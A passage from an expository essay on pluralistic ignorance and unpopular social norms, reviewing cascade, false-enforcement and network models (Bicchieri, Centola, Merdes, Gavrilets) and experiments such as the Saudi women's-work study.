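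where *b* and *s* are the numbers of beer and soda orders she has seen, with her own taste added to one side as if it were one more order.

Her taste therefore serves as evidence in the same way as a farmer's garden trial, with accuracy *p*. Neill points out that the 1999 version by Bicchieri and Fukui is thus formally identical to an informational cascade model in which people try to find out what the majority prefers. The rule from the binary model of Bikhchandani and colleagues also applies, so a lead of two is enough to make each person ignore her own taste.

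### One trendsetter and a coin

If there is only one trendsetter, she orders beer one time in ten. When she does, the beer lovers order it too. Each soda lover weighs her order for beer against their own taste for soda, finds the odds even, and tosses a coin. About 55 percent of the class then orders beer, although only 10 percent like it.

Bicchieri calls this a partial cascade. A complete one is very unlikely, because every soda lover's coin toss would have to come up beer. Even with only nine soda lovers, the chance of that is 1 in 512.

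The partial cascade occurs only because people toss a coin to break ties. A soda lover who has no idea what the majority wants has no reason to order a drink she dislikes, but she tosses a coin because Bicchieri sets her β at exactly zero. If β were 0.01, she and everyone else who likes soda would order it, and 90 percent of the class would drink soda instead of 45 percent. Bicchieri acknowledges that partial cascades disappear if people break ties by following their own taste.

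With an even number of trendsetters, the coin makes no difference to how a norm forms. If their orders are evenly split, each conformist follows her own taste. Otherwise, one drink leads by at least two orders, so her taste can't change the outcome. In the seed model, by contrast, the coin accounted for about nine of the 25 percentage points of wrong cascades.

### Two trendsetters or more

With two trendsetters and a 90 percent majority, there are three possible outcomes:

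- **Both order soda (81 percent).** Everyone else orders soda too, in what Bicchieri calls a positive cascade.
- **They order different drinks (18 percent).** Their orders cancel, everyone orders what she likes, and there is no cascade.
- **Both order beer (1 percent).** Everyone else orders beer. This is a negative cascade, in which the group converges on what the majority privately dislikes.

In the negative cascade, the two orders give odds of 81 to 1 in favor of a beer-loving majority. A soda lover's own taste reduces the odds to 9 to 1. She concludes that she is probably in the 10 percent minority and orders beer, and every other soda lover does the same.

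With more trendsetters, the result depends on how many of them happen to like beer. The probability that exactly *q* out of *z* do is

C(*z*, *q*) × (1 − *p*)^*q* × *p*^(*z* − *q*)

where C(*z*, *q*) is the number of ways to pick *q* people out of *z*. The formula printed in the chapter has the two groups the wrong way round. It would give an 81 percent chance that both of two trendsetters belong to the 10 percent minority. This is only a slip in the labels, because the simulation results in the chapter's appendix agree with the correct formula. Here are some of them.

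| Size of majority | Trendsetters | Negative cascade | Positive cascade | No cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| 90% | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 2 | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| 70% | 10 | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| 55% | 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 50% | 23% |
| 55% | 20 | 25% | 59% | 16% |

For large majorities, more trendsetters mean fewer negative cascades, because a larger sample is more likely to be representative. For a 55 percent majority, the chance of a negative cascade first rises, to about 26 percent with ten trendsetters, because a norm forms more often. No norm forms when trendsetters are evenly split, which happens half the time with two trendsetters and less often with more. When a norm does form, the chance that it is the unpopular one falls steadily, from 40 percent with two trendsetters to 34 percent with ten and 30 percent with 20.

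Unpopular norms are less likely to form when the trendsetters choose simultaneously, because the trendsetters can't copy each other. If people chose one at a time and their signals were right 90 percent of the time, 6 percent of groups would end up in the wrong cascade. With four trendsetters choosing at once, about 0.4 percent would.

People may also give their own taste more weight than Bayes' rule allows, as many participants in urn experiments did with their own signals. Bicchieri notes that this would make unpopular norms harder to establish. If everyone gave her own taste slightly more weight than two orders, a lead of two orders would no longer be enough to start a cascade. With a 70 percent majority and ten trendsetters, the chance of a negative cascade would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent.

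### How unpopular a norm can be

In Bicchieri's model, a practice that 90 percent of a group dislikes has at most about a 1 percent chance of becoming the norm. The table therefore doesn't support the word "easily" in Bicchieri's conclusion that even an extremely small minority can easily steer a group's behavior.

Arranging the same ingredients differently would not raise this very much. Eyster and Rabin (2010) prove that if two possibilities start out equally likely, people who reason correctly can be 99 percent confident in the false one no more than about 1 percent of the time, whatever they observe. An outsider who sees two orders for beer on this campus should be almost 99 percent confident that most students like beer, so if she reasons correctly, she can't often be wrong.

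There are many groups and customs, so events with a probability of 1 percent do happen. Still, the model fits mildly unpopular norms much better than hated ones.

Hated norms become more likely if the trendsetters aren't a random sample. Suppose beer lovers are three times as likely as soda lovers to speak up first. A quarter of the trendsetters then like beer, and the chance that two trendsetters both order it is about 6 percent. If beer lovers are ten times as likely to speak up first, that chance rises to about 28 percent. The prison guards with the hardest views, who thought of themselves as spokesmen for everyone else, may have had this kind of influence. But their colleagues would have to overlook the bias, a mistake that isn't in Bicchieri's model.

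If a few early choices matter this much, similar groups should end up with different norms. Bicchieri cites experiments by Bettenhausen and Murnighan in which small groups had to divide research money, and each group quickly formed its own norms about sharing it. This fits the model, but the members talked to each other, so they may have worked out their norms together instead of guessing what the others wanted.

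### Two deviations

Suppose both trendsetters have ordered beer and everyone else has followed. Nobody, including the trendsetters, now wants to order soda, but people sometimes make mistakes. In one of Bicchieri's examples, a manager who intends to bribe an official misreads some information and decides this is a bad time to pay. His colleagues see only that he didn't pay, and may conclude that he disapproves of bribery.

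Bicchieri assumes that when people see someone break the norm, they put a small probability, ε, on its being a mistake. Otherwise they take it as a sign of what the person really likes. An order for soda then has a likelihood ratio of

(*p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε) / (*p*ε + (1 − *p*)(1 − ε))

in favor of a soda-loving majority. With *p* = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is about 6.1 to 1. It would be 9 to 1 if nobody ever made mistakes.

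A soda lover starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the majority shares her taste. After seeing one person order soda, she puts the odds at 0.68 to 1 and keeps ordering beer. After seeing a second, she puts them at 4.2 to 1 and switches to soda. A beer lover who has seen the same two orders still puts the odds of a soda-loving majority at about 1 to 19, so she keeps ordering beer. Each person now drinks what she prefers, and the norm has collapsed.

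Two deviations are enough only if people think mistakes are fairly rare. Working through the inequality gives the condition

ε < √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / (1 + 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))

For *p* = 0.9, ε must be below 0.1875. Bicchieri assumes that ε is much smaller than 1 but doesn't calculate the limit, which is about 0.25 for a 55 percent majority and 0.08 for a 99 percent majority. If people think that 30 percent of deviations are mistakes, a norm that 90 percent dislike can survive three deviations but not a fourth. If they think that 40 percent are mistakes, it takes seven deviations to end the norm.

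If people are certain that every deviation is sincere, a single order for soda brings a soda lover's odds to exactly even. Half of the soda lovers then switch if they break the tie by tossing a coin, and all of them switch if they break it by following their own taste. If they doubt even slightly that the order was sincere, they keep drinking beer until someone else deviates.

In general, if ε is small enough, the number of deviations needed equals the lead that the trendsetters gave the norm, no matter how many people have followed since. The original cascade model is fragile for the same reason, which is why one weak report could stop a million farmers.

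But this result makes it hard to explain why unpopular norms last, which is what Bicchieri set out to do. Suppose 100 students go out every night, everyone sees every order, and each student orders soda by mistake one time in a hundred. The chance that at least two mistakes have occurred is 26 percent after the first night, 60 percent after the second and 96 percent after the fifth. A norm that most of the class disliked would probably collapse within a week.

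### Whose choices count as evidence

The two deviations have to outweigh only the two trendsetters, even if 100 conformists have also ordered beer. Bicchieri excludes the conformists' orders because conformists choose without regard to their own tastes, so "their behavior is uninformative to others". That is true, but the students would have to know it to ignore those orders, and a page earlier Bicchieri writes that "everyone believes other people's compliance to reveal a genuine preference".

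If they do believe this, the 100 conformists count as 100 more beer lovers. A soda lover then thinks she has seen 102 sincere orders for beer. Counting her own taste for soda, she needs to see 102 orders for soda before she switches if she thinks nobody orders soda by mistake, or 123 if she thinks 5 percent of soda orders are mistakes. The norm now ends only when roughly as many people have openly broken it as followed it, so each new follower strengthens it.

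Bicchieri comes close to saying this in a footnote. She holds ε fixed in her calculation, but notes that if people became more certain as they saw more conformity, their false beliefs about the majority would grow stronger over time. Her account of the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s is similar. She writes that people who bought bulbs because others were buying them didn't realize that those others were imitators too.

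However, it is strange for students to think everyone is sincere, because they know that at least 10 percent of the class dislikes the usual drink, whichever it is. If all 100 conformists had ordered what they liked, about ten would have ordered soda. The chance that none would is about 1 in 38,000. Perfect conformity is therefore good evidence that some students are hiding what they like.

Bicchieri has an answer to this, because she also assumes that people expect the minority to conform, but that assumption doesn't make the norm fragile again. Suppose the students think that the minority, whichever it is, hides so well that 99 percent of the followers' orders are for the majority's favorite drink. Each order for beer or soda is then even stronger evidence than before. It now takes 101 deviations, instead of 102, before the soda lovers feel free to order soda.

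### Naive inference

The students' mistake is a form of naive inference, which laboratory experiments have also found. Eyster and Rabin see it as a lapse of attention, in which people don't consider what the others were copying. Bicchieri's students make the mistake for a different reason, but they overcount the evidence in the same way.

In the simple model with two choices, naive people act exactly as rational people do. Once one choice is ahead by two, they follow it and keep choosing it. But naive people's confidence keeps growing until they are practically certain, even if the signals are so weak that nearly half of all such crowds are wrong. So Bicchieri's results on how norms form hold for both kinds of follower, but her result on how norms collapse holds only for people who discount copied choices. An observer couldn't tell the two kinds of group apart until somebody broke the norm.

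Naive inference can also lead people to the wrong answer under the two conditions that let rational people learn the truth, signals of unlimited strength and a continuous range of actions. Eyster and Rabin study a case with both. The third person in a naive group counts the first person's signal twice, because the second person's choice already reflects it. The fourth counts it four times and the tenth 256 times. In simulations, about 11 percent of these groups became almost certain of the wrong answer.

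They also show that this can happen to three people who take turns forever, each getting a new private signal every turn. Although each would eventually learn the truth alone, together they may all become certain of something false, because each keeps hearing the other two repeat her own early opinion. Something similar may happen to people who have worked together for years, so long acquaintance doesn't necessarily correct the mistake.

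Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think it unrealistic to expect people to completely discount copied choices when all their neighbors pick the same restaurant, stock or drug. Some experimental evidence supports this view. Eyster and Rabin cite work by Kübler and Weizsäcker, who found that longer cascades are more stable, as we would expect if people count every choice as new evidence. But those participants were guessing about facts. People might be better at guessing what others like, since they can learn from their own case, or worse, since nobody ever announces the answer.

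### Followers who see through some of it

Most people are probably neither perfectly naive nor perfectly rational. Suppose a soda lover thinks some of the people who came after the trendsetters ordered what they liked, while the rest would have ordered beer whatever they liked. Anyone who orders soda must then be sincere. The next table shows how many deviations it takes to change her mind if *p* is 0.9 and the two trendsetters ordered beer.

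| Followers she thinks are sincere | After 10 followers | After 100 followers | After 1,000 followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One in ten | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Half | 4 | 26 | 250 |
| All | 12 | 102 | 1,002 |

Only the top row has the fragility Bicchieri describes. Even if the soda lover thinks nine out of ten followers are just going along, the norm gets steadily harder to break.

The norm lasts because she believes that some of the others order what they like, when none of them do. Her belief can sustain the norm only if it is false. If one in ten of the first 100 followers had ordered what they liked, about nine of them would have ordered soda, and five would have been enough to change her mind.

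A student in the top row knows that the others would order beer whatever their own tastes, so she is no longer fully in pluralistic ignorance. She still thinks the majority probably likes beer, but only because the first two people did, and she stays 90 percent sure however many people join in after them. Her mistake comes from an unlucky small sample. She doesn't much resemble the churchgoers of Elm Hollow or Kauffman's prison guards, who had watched each other for years and took what they saw at face value.

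Unpopular norms may still be fragile where people see or remember little. A naive student who remembers only the last ten orders will switch once five of them are for soda, even if thousands of people ordered beer before that. A small group of friends could bring this about in one evening by agreeing to order soda, but it would hardly ever happen by accident. If each order has a 1 percent chance of being a slip, the odds against five slips in ten orders are about 40 million to one.

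## Why some unpopular norms last

Some norms that scholars suspect of being unpopular have lasted for generations. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) mentions bans on marriage between castes, honor killings, and infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting. If people discount the choices of those who were only copying, an unpopular norm should fall after a couple of open deviations. Nobody knows how many people who upheld these customs privately disliked them, but it is hard to believe that nobody ever broke them.

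Naive inference is one possible explanation for why some unpopular norms last, but it leaves out punishment. If a student's friends mock her for ordering soda, she was right to fear ordering it, whatever they privately like to drink.

### Punishing others to look sincere

Someone may obey a norm she privately dislikes because others will punish her for breaking it, but it is harder to see why she would punish others for breaking it. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, call this kind of punishment false enforcement. They build on Kuran's suggestion that someone who merely complies may look like an opportunist, and that rebuking deviants as well makes her look like a true believer.

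A student who drinks only to fit in may worry that the others can tell. If she teases the one person who ordered soda, she seems to like drinking for its own sake. She also makes the next student afraid, and he may tease others to protect himself. Similarly, people accused in witch hunts could save themselves by naming their neighbors.

Centola and colleagues simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbors. A few are true believers, who always follow the norm. The rest dislike it, but not equally strongly. Each of them has a conviction, *S*, somewhere between 0 and 0.38, and responds to the pressure around her, which is the share of her neighbors who punish deviance minus the share who punish compliance. Her rules are

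comply if pressure > *S*

punish deviants as well if pressure > *S* + 0.125

The 0.125 is the extra burden of punishing. True believers punish for a different reason. They want others to obey, and they punish only if more than one in eight of their neighbors are breaking the norm.

At the start, everyone acts on her own belief and nobody punishes anyone. Five true believers scattered among 995 opponents have little effect, but if the five live next to each other, the norm almost always takes over. An opponent who lives next to three of them feels a pressure of 3/8, which is enough to make her punish others if her conviction is below 0.25, as it is for about two thirds of the opponents. Her neighbors then feel pressure from her as well as from the believers, and the norm spreads outward. Eventually the believers see so little deviance that they stop punishing, leaving only people who dislike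 the norm to enforce it.

Adding five equally stubborn opponents didn't stop the norm from spreading, but it mattered who could see whom. When everyone could see everyone else, five believers were too few to put pressure on anybody, and believers had to make up about a third of the population to have much effect. The norm also spread less often and less far when Centola and colleagues replaced more than about 1 percent of the local links with random links between distant people, and above 10 percent it didn't spread at all. News and diseases travel faster through such links, but a person starts punishing others only after several neighbors pressure her at once, and random links break up the clusters of neighbors who could do so.

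Centola and colleagues interpret these results as a sampling problem, in which people see only their neighbors and so overestimate support for the norm. But people in the simulation respond to punishment and never estimate support, so publishing everyone's private opinion would not change their behavior. It might change behavior a lot in a real group, because people have little reason to look sincere if everyone knows there are hardly any believers to impress.

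### Wine and nonsense

Willer and colleagues tested whether people do this. They gave 52 students three cups of non-alcoholic wine from the same bottle, with vinegar added to one cup. Each student believed that five other tasters were rating the wines over a computer network, but all five were simulated. Four of them praised wine A and rated wine B, which was identical to A, below the wine with vinegar. The student then rated the wines. Finally, the fifth simulated taster, unlike the other four, rated B as highly as A.

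The tasters then graded each other's skill, half of them in public and half anonymously. Of the 51 students included in the analysis, 27 had gone along with the group by rating B below A. These students gave the lone dissenter lower grades than the four who had agreed with each other when they graded in public, but higher grades when they graded anonymously. Students who hadn't gone along with the group graded the dissenter higher in both cases.

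The two wines were the same, yet 11 other students rated B above A, so some of the 27 may have made random errors of taste rather than conformed. But such errors wouldn't explain why the grades depended on whether others could see them.

In a second experiment, 76 students graded a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The experimenters attributed it to a distinguished Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56, where an A counts as 4. Those who graded it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Again, students who had joined in the praise marked down the lone critic when their grades were public, but rated the critic about the same as they rated everyone else when their grades were private.

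False enforcement makes sense only if it convinces people. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had publicly praised the same passage, and guessed what this person privately thought of it. They guessed a private opinion of about 7.7 out of 10 when the person had rated a fellow admirer's competence 8 out of 10 and a critic's 3, but 6.3 when the person had rated both 5. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the critic's lower rating and how much from the admirer's higher one. Students who thought the passage was bad were no more suspicious than the rest.

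These experiments show that strangers will falsely enforce a judgment when they have nothing to lose and aren't quite sure the judgment is wrong. The doubt seems to matter, because when simulated tasters praised wine with vinegar in it in a pilot study, the 18 students disagreed with them. A prison guard who hates cruelty has no such doubt about his own feelings, but he has far more to lose than a student tasting wine. Willer and colleagues suggest that stronger pressure might overcome such certainty, but they didn't test this.

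A researcher could detect false enforcement in a real group by comparing what people do openly with what they do in secret. A guard who believes in harshness will report a lenient colleague even on an anonymous form, while one who is pretending will do it only where others can see. If people had only imagined that others would punish them, hardly anyone would punish the first person to deviate. Merdes (2017) notes in *Growing Unpopular Norms* that the field studies of drinking, prisons and segregation contain no evidence of false enforcement, and that it is hard to detect. Those studies mostly compared private opinions with guesses about other people's opinions, so they would probably have missed it.

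### Crowds that include open dissenters

A norm can also last without punishment if people are bad enough at learning what others prefer. In Neill's model, people choose between Coke and Pepsi one after another, and 75 percent prefer Coke. Some always order what they like. The others treat every earlier order as sincere. They order whichever drink is ahead, and follow their own taste only if the two are tied.

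| Share who follow the crowd | Chance that Pepsi wins | Share who then drink Pepsi |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.5% | 85% |
| 40% | 6.9% | 55% |
| 20% | 0% | – |

So the majority can end up drinking what it dislikes even if most people ignore the crowd. This is more likely if the minority is less willing than the majority to follow the crowd. If half of the Coke lovers but only 10 percent of the Pepsi lovers are followers, followers still make up 40 percent of the population, but the chance that Pepsi wins rises from 6.9 to 16 percent.

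Bicchieri's norm collapses when a couple of people openly order soda, but the norm in Neill's model survives frequent orders for Coke because followers consider only which drink is ahead. When 80 percent of people are followers, 15 percent of orders are still for Coke after Pepsi has become the norm. But once Pepsi leads by five orders, the chance that the lead ever disappears is about 1 in 5,800. When 40 percent are followers, Pepsi needs a lead of about 43 orders for the norm to be equally secure.

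The followers could work out their mistake if they knew how many of them there were. If most people really preferred Pepsi, only 5 percent would order Coke, because only a fifth of the Coke-loving minority would dare to. When followers see 15 percent order it, they should realize that something is wrong. The followers in Neill's model don't reason like this, and real people may not either, since they rarely know how many of those around them are following the crowd.

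The size of the first group to choose strongly affects the outcome. In simulations where nearly everyone cares a lot about public opinion, Pepsi wins about 25 percent of the time if people choose one by one, 2 percent if they choose in groups of ten, and almost never if they choose in groups of 100. Fernández-Duque also studied group size in *The probability of pluralistic ignorance* (2022). In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2026), Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand describe the model used there as a game in which people act in sequence and their private attitudes never change.

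### Norms that outlive their founders' tastes

Merdes criticizes Bicchieri's model for three reasons. It has only two steps, so it can't show how a norm changes over time. It allows only two actions, so it can't represent a group that is somewhat wrong about what most people want, as students are when they overestimate how comfortable others are with drinking. And it depends on trendsetters with a special psychology, although people may be influential simply because of their position in a network.

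In Merdes's own model, each person prefers one point on a scale from 1 to 11, and all points are equally common. The first 40 people act on their own preferences. Newcomers then join one at a time, and each links to ten people in the network, usually ones who already have many links. The newcomer adopts the median of those ten people's behaviors and her own preference, and she never changes her behavior afterward.

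In one run with 1,000 people, behavior clustered tightly around a norm that was 0.73 points from the average preference. An ordinary set of founders can produce a gap like this, because the average of 40 random preferences typically misses the middle of the scale by about half a point. As more people joined, the average preference moved toward the middle, but the norm followed much more slowly.

The best-connected people, many of whom joined early, had most of the influence. Over many runs, the preferences of the top 5 percent explained about half of the variation in the norm, while the average preference of the whole population explained only 8 percent. Adding a single source that everyone could see, such as a state broadcaster, pulled the norm toward that source. It was only one of the 11 values that each newcomer considered, but it also influenced her through the people she copied.

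If a group's founders were unrepresentative, giving newcomers more links to existing members can entrench an unpopular norm, because a newcomer with 50 links gives her own preference less weight than one with five.

Merdes compares this lag to what Shamir and Shamir found in Israel before the 1992 election. Private opinion had moved toward giving up territory, but people's impression of public opinion hardly changed until the votes were counted. The comparison is only partly fair, because Israelis changed their minds, whereas in the model nobody does and the average moves only because new people arrive. The model also assumes some of what it is supposed to explain, since a norm will be slow to change if nobody who has adopted it ever reconsiders.

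A gap of 0.73 on an 11-point scale is also rather small. Like Bicchieri's model, this one explains norms that differ somewhat from what people prefer better than it explains norms that nearly everyone hates.

If a norm lasts for this reason, it should reflect what the founders or best-connected members wanted more closely than what current members want. Others should react to violations with surprise more than punishment. Reliable news about what others want should also weaken the norm, because nothing else sustains it. Neill makes the same prediction for the Pepsi drinkers, whose norm might not survive an opinion poll even though it can survive any number of open dissenters.

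### When everyone knows and nobody moves

Some unpopular norms would last even if a poll showed everyone how unpopular they were. Neill gives the example of a country where everyone drives on the right although most people would rather drive on the left. Telling drivers about each other's preferences wouldn't make it safe for any of them to switch, because their safety depends on which side the others actually drive on.

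Many less obvious cases have the same structure. Suppose that everyone in an office stays late and hates it. Leaving on time is worth 1 to each person, but it makes her look lazy next to those who stay, so she loses 2 multiplied by the share of her colleagues who stay. If all of them stay, she gains 1 and loses 2 by leaving. Leaving is better for her only when fewer than half of the others stay. Even if everyone knows all of this, including that everyone else hates staying late too, they will keep doing it.

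An unpopular norm can be a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their own behavior while the others keep to theirs. Centola and colleagues point out that punishment can produce such an equilibrium. If everyone punishes both those who break a norm and those who tolerate it, each person does best to join in, even if all of them wish the norm would disappear. Under some honor codes, for example, a student who doesn't report a cheat is also guilty, and so is anyone who doesn't report *that* student. Such rules give people a reason to punish others besides wanting to seem sincere.

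Macy adds that the threat can be credible, meaning people would have good reason to carry it out if someone broke the norm. But he also says that game theory doesn't explain how a group gets into this position. In the 2005 simulation, a population with no true believers would keep punishing deviants forever if it started out doing so, but it couldn't reach that state if everyone started out doing as they liked and could see everyone else.

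Merdes thinks some bribery is like this, because a firm that stops paying bribes loses contracts to firms that keep paying them. Merdes also suggests that one could refuse to call such practices norms. That seems too strict, because the expectations behind a social norm, as Bicchieri defines it, can be entirely correct.

A researcher could distinguish this kind of trap from pluralistic ignorance by asking the office workers whether they would leave on time if they learned that most of their colleagues wanted to, and whether they would if they learned that most of their colleagues were going to. Workers who are only mistaken about each other's wishes should say yes to the first question, while workers in a real trap should say yes only to the second. Publishing a poll is a less clean test, because workers may take it as a sign that the others are about to leave on time, and do so themselves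 for that reason.

### Coming to believe in the norm

People who act against their own opinion for long enough may change that opinion, as male students in Prentice and Miller's drinking study tended to do. In one version of the simulation by Centola and colleagues, such changes of opinion destroyed the norm, although one would expect them to make it more secure.

In that version, each round of false enforcement brings a person slightly closer to believing in the norm, and people with weak convictions convert first. By round 80, every opponent was enforcing the norm. The norm collapsed around round 560, and by round 600, two thirds of the population refused to comply. At the rate Centola and colleagues chose, at most about 15 percent of the opponents could have converted by then.

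Opponents who converted to the norm kept following it but stopped punishing others. They no longer had any disbelief to hide, and they didn't believe in the norm strongly enough to punish others on principle. Some of their neighbors then felt less pressure and stopped punishing people too, and eventually many stopped complying. The norm couldn't come back because the original believers needed weak-willed opponents to recruit, and those were the people who had converted.

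This result depends heavily on assuming that converts are lukewarm. If they were as zealous as the original believers, they would keep punishing any deviants they saw, and the norm might well survive. The finding is best taken as a warning that persuading enforcers to believe in a norm can lead them to stop enforcing it.

If conversion is occurring, repeated anonymous surveys of the same people should show private support growing the longer they belong to the group. Comparing newcomers with veterans once isn't enough, because the people who hated the norm most may have left.

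### Strict and permissive cultures

Most of these models keep private attitudes fixed, but Gavrilets and colleagues let actions, attitudes and beliefs about others change together. They examine how the result differs between what they call tight cultures, where norms are strict and people suffer for dissenting, and loose ones, where people tolerate deviance and act more on their own values.

Everyone in the model faces an old norm and a new one that may be better for them. A person can publicly support the new norm (*x* = 1), support the old one (*x* = −1), or stay silent (*x* = 0). Her private attitude, *y*, lies between −1 and 1, and so does *m*, her estimate of the average attitude. She picks the action with the highest utility:

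*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*mx*

The first term is the material benefit of the new norm, and the second is what she loses by taking any public position. The last two are the satisfaction of acting on her own view and of agreeing with what she thinks others believe. In a tight culture *k*₁ is small and *k*₂ is large, and in a loose culture it is the other way around.

Suppose that *b* and *c* are both 0.2, as in the published simulations, and that the two weights have illustrative values of 0.8 and 0.2. A woman moderately favors the new norm (*y* = 0.5) but thinks most people moderately oppose it (*m* = −0.5). In the loose culture, she gets 0.3 from supporting the new norm, so she speaks up. In the tight culture, she would get −0.3 from supporting the new norm and −0.1 from supporting the old one, so she says nothing. If she thought the others were strongly opposed (*m* = −0.9),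 she would still speak up in the loose culture, but in the tight one she would publicly support the old norm despite disliking it.

After acting, she revises both her attitude and her estimate. If *a* is the average position of everyone who took one, then

new *y* = *y* + α₁(*x* − *y*) + β₁|*a*|(*a* − *y*) + γ₁*b*

new *m* = *m* + α₂(*y* − *m*) + β₂(*a* − *m*) + γ₂*b*

A person's attitude shifts toward what she has just done, what others do, and what benefits her. Her estimate of others' attitudes shifts toward her own attitude, what others do, and, usually less strongly, what benefits her.

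Pluralistic ignorance can arise even if nobody lies or keeps quiet. When a new norm starts to look attractive, people's attitudes change before their behavior does. Others can't see the change until people act on it, and the first few who do barely affect the average, so estimates of public opinion lag behind actual opinion. The gap grows, peaks and then shrinks as more people switch. It peaks sooner and higher in loose cultures, because attitudes change faster there, but lasts longer in tight cultures, where change is slower.

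Gavrilets and colleagues simulated 10,000 people for 25,000 rounds. By the end, the misperception had disappeared, and so had public support for norms that people privately disliked. Yet the old norm sometimes survived even though the new one was better for everyone. This happened when people started out strongly attached to the old norm or when the benefit of changing was small. Conformity sustained the old norm in tight cultures, while its supporters' convictions sustained it in loose ones. When the new norm had a benefit, it ended up more common in tight cultures, because conformity eventually led reluctant people to adopt it, whereas people with strong convictions in loose cultures held out.

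The people who still follow the old norm at the end have come to agree with it, so the model explains how a harmful norm can last in the long run, but not how an unpopular one can. A norm can still be unpopular for a long time before then. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that 500 rounds might take 50 to 100 days for something like recycling, which people do several times a day, but 10 to 40 years for opinions about abortion, which come up weekly or monthly. At that rate, 25,000 rounds would take 500 to 2,000 years for abortion, so a misperception that lasts that many rounds may as well be permanent.

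An unpopular norm may also be permanent if people see only part of the population. In their main simulations, Gavrilets and colleagues assumed that everyone observes the same average. When they added a social network, local misperceptions could persist indefinitely.

The paper recommends a different remedy for each kind of culture. In tight cultures, it recommends first making it less risky to speak up, for example through anonymity or legal protection, because people there already hold views that they are afraid to express. Once enough of them speak up, others can follow. For loose cultures, the abstract recommends publicizing the benefits of the new norm to change attitudes, while the statement of significance says that accurate information works best. The discussion section combines the two, arguing that news of the benefits changes attitudes quickly but beliefs about others change more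 slowly, so opinion polls or public pledges are also needed. For cultures in between, the paper suggests combining direct benefits with visible support from peers.

The advice about benefits and costs follows fairly directly from the model, which represents them as *b* and *c*. The advice about polls is more of an extrapolation, because people in the model learn about each other only by watching what others do and looking at themselves. The differences between cultures are also assumptions. Gavrilets and colleagues based them on psychological research, but chose the formulas linking tightness to each weight for simplicity and haven't yet fitted those formulas to data.

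They do cite a study of 55 countries, which found that people misjudged each other's views on climate change more in loose cultures than in tight ones. That fits the model if misjudgment in the loose countries was near its peak at the time of the survey. But the model would also fit the opposite result if the survey had come later, when beliefs about others had caught up with private attitudes in the loose countries but were still adjusting in the tight ones. Testing the explanation would take surveys of the same population over many years. If the explanation is right, private attitudes should change first and beliefs about others should follow, even among people who say openly what they think.

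## What happens when people learn what others want

Telling people what others want and seeing what they do is a quicker test than years of surveys. Both cascade models predict that credible public news can end a bad norm, though in Bicchieri's model the news has to be about what other people want.

A message about what others want can fail because people don't believe it, or because they believe it but don't act on it. Researchers who measure only behavior can't tell which happened.

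### A laboratory test

In *'Everybody's doing it'*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019) tested experimentally whether bad norms last because of pluralistic ignorance or because people would be trapped in them even if they knew each other's preferences. The results clearly supported pluralistic ignorance. Whether a bad norm persisted also depended on the strength of social interactions.

The example of the office where everyone hates staying late suggests why the strength of interactions would matter. If a worker lost at most 0.8 by looking lazy, instead of 2, she would lose less than the 1 she gains by leaving on time, and the norm would collapse without any poll. When she can lose up to 2, a poll helps only if it makes her expect more than half of the others to leave on time.

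The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that an unpopular norm could persist among well-informed people. Outside the laboratory, a researcher also has to find out what people want and convince them that the findings are true.

### Saudi husbands

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tried this in Saudi Arabia, where fewer than 15 percent of women had jobs in 2017 and husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives worked. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and seated them in groups of about 30 from the same area. The average man knew half of the others in the room. Each man answered anonymously on his phone whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then guessed how many of the others had said yes, with a prize for the closest guess. Eighty-seven percent said yes, and about three quarters underestimated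 how many of the others had.

A random half of the men then saw a chart of their group's actual answers. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of those who hadn't seen the chart, 23 percent chose the service, compared with 32 percent of those who had. The increase came from the men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21 to about 33 percent. The other men signed up about 31 percent of the time whether or not they saw the chart. One would expect this pattern if a mistaken belief had been holding some men back.

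The size of the effect is uncertain. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), which reuses the data, gives a difference of 8.5 percentage points, about 2.1 times its standard error, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and reached about three quarters of them. Those who had seen the chart still gave higher estimates of their neighbors' support for women's work than the other men did. According to their husbands, 16 percent of the wives in this group had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the other group, and 6 percent had interviewed for one, compared with 1 percent. More wives in this group also had such a job, but the difference was too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

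Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a survey company that was offering about 300 women a one-day job, either making calls from home or interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. The company told a random group of them that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up there from 15 to 26 percent.

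The men could have been telling the researchers what they thought they wanted to hear. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues gave some men in the national survey a list of opinions, including one on women's work, and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal his view on any one of them. Comparing their totals with those of men whose list left out the opinion on women's work gave an estimate of 80 percent support, almost the same as when they asked directly. In another survey, men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives judged others' views quite accurately, while those who rarely discussed it were far off. Men who already know that their friends agree with them may also find the subject easier to raise, but silence similarly led people in Elm Hollow to misjudge one another's views.

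People can underestimate how many others agree with them and still know that they are in the majority. A man might think that 20 of his 30 neighbors agree with him when 26 do. In Bicchieri's formula, conformists care only about which side is larger, so correcting his estimate should change nothing. Bursztyn and colleagues have in mind a fear of stigma, and he may fear stigma even from a minority. If he does, it helps him to learn that the minority is smaller than he thought.

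Even so, two thirds of the men who saw the chart took the gift card. Some had little use for the service, since about two thirds of all the men said their wives already had jobs, mostly at home. Others may have had their own objections.

### When the majority means it

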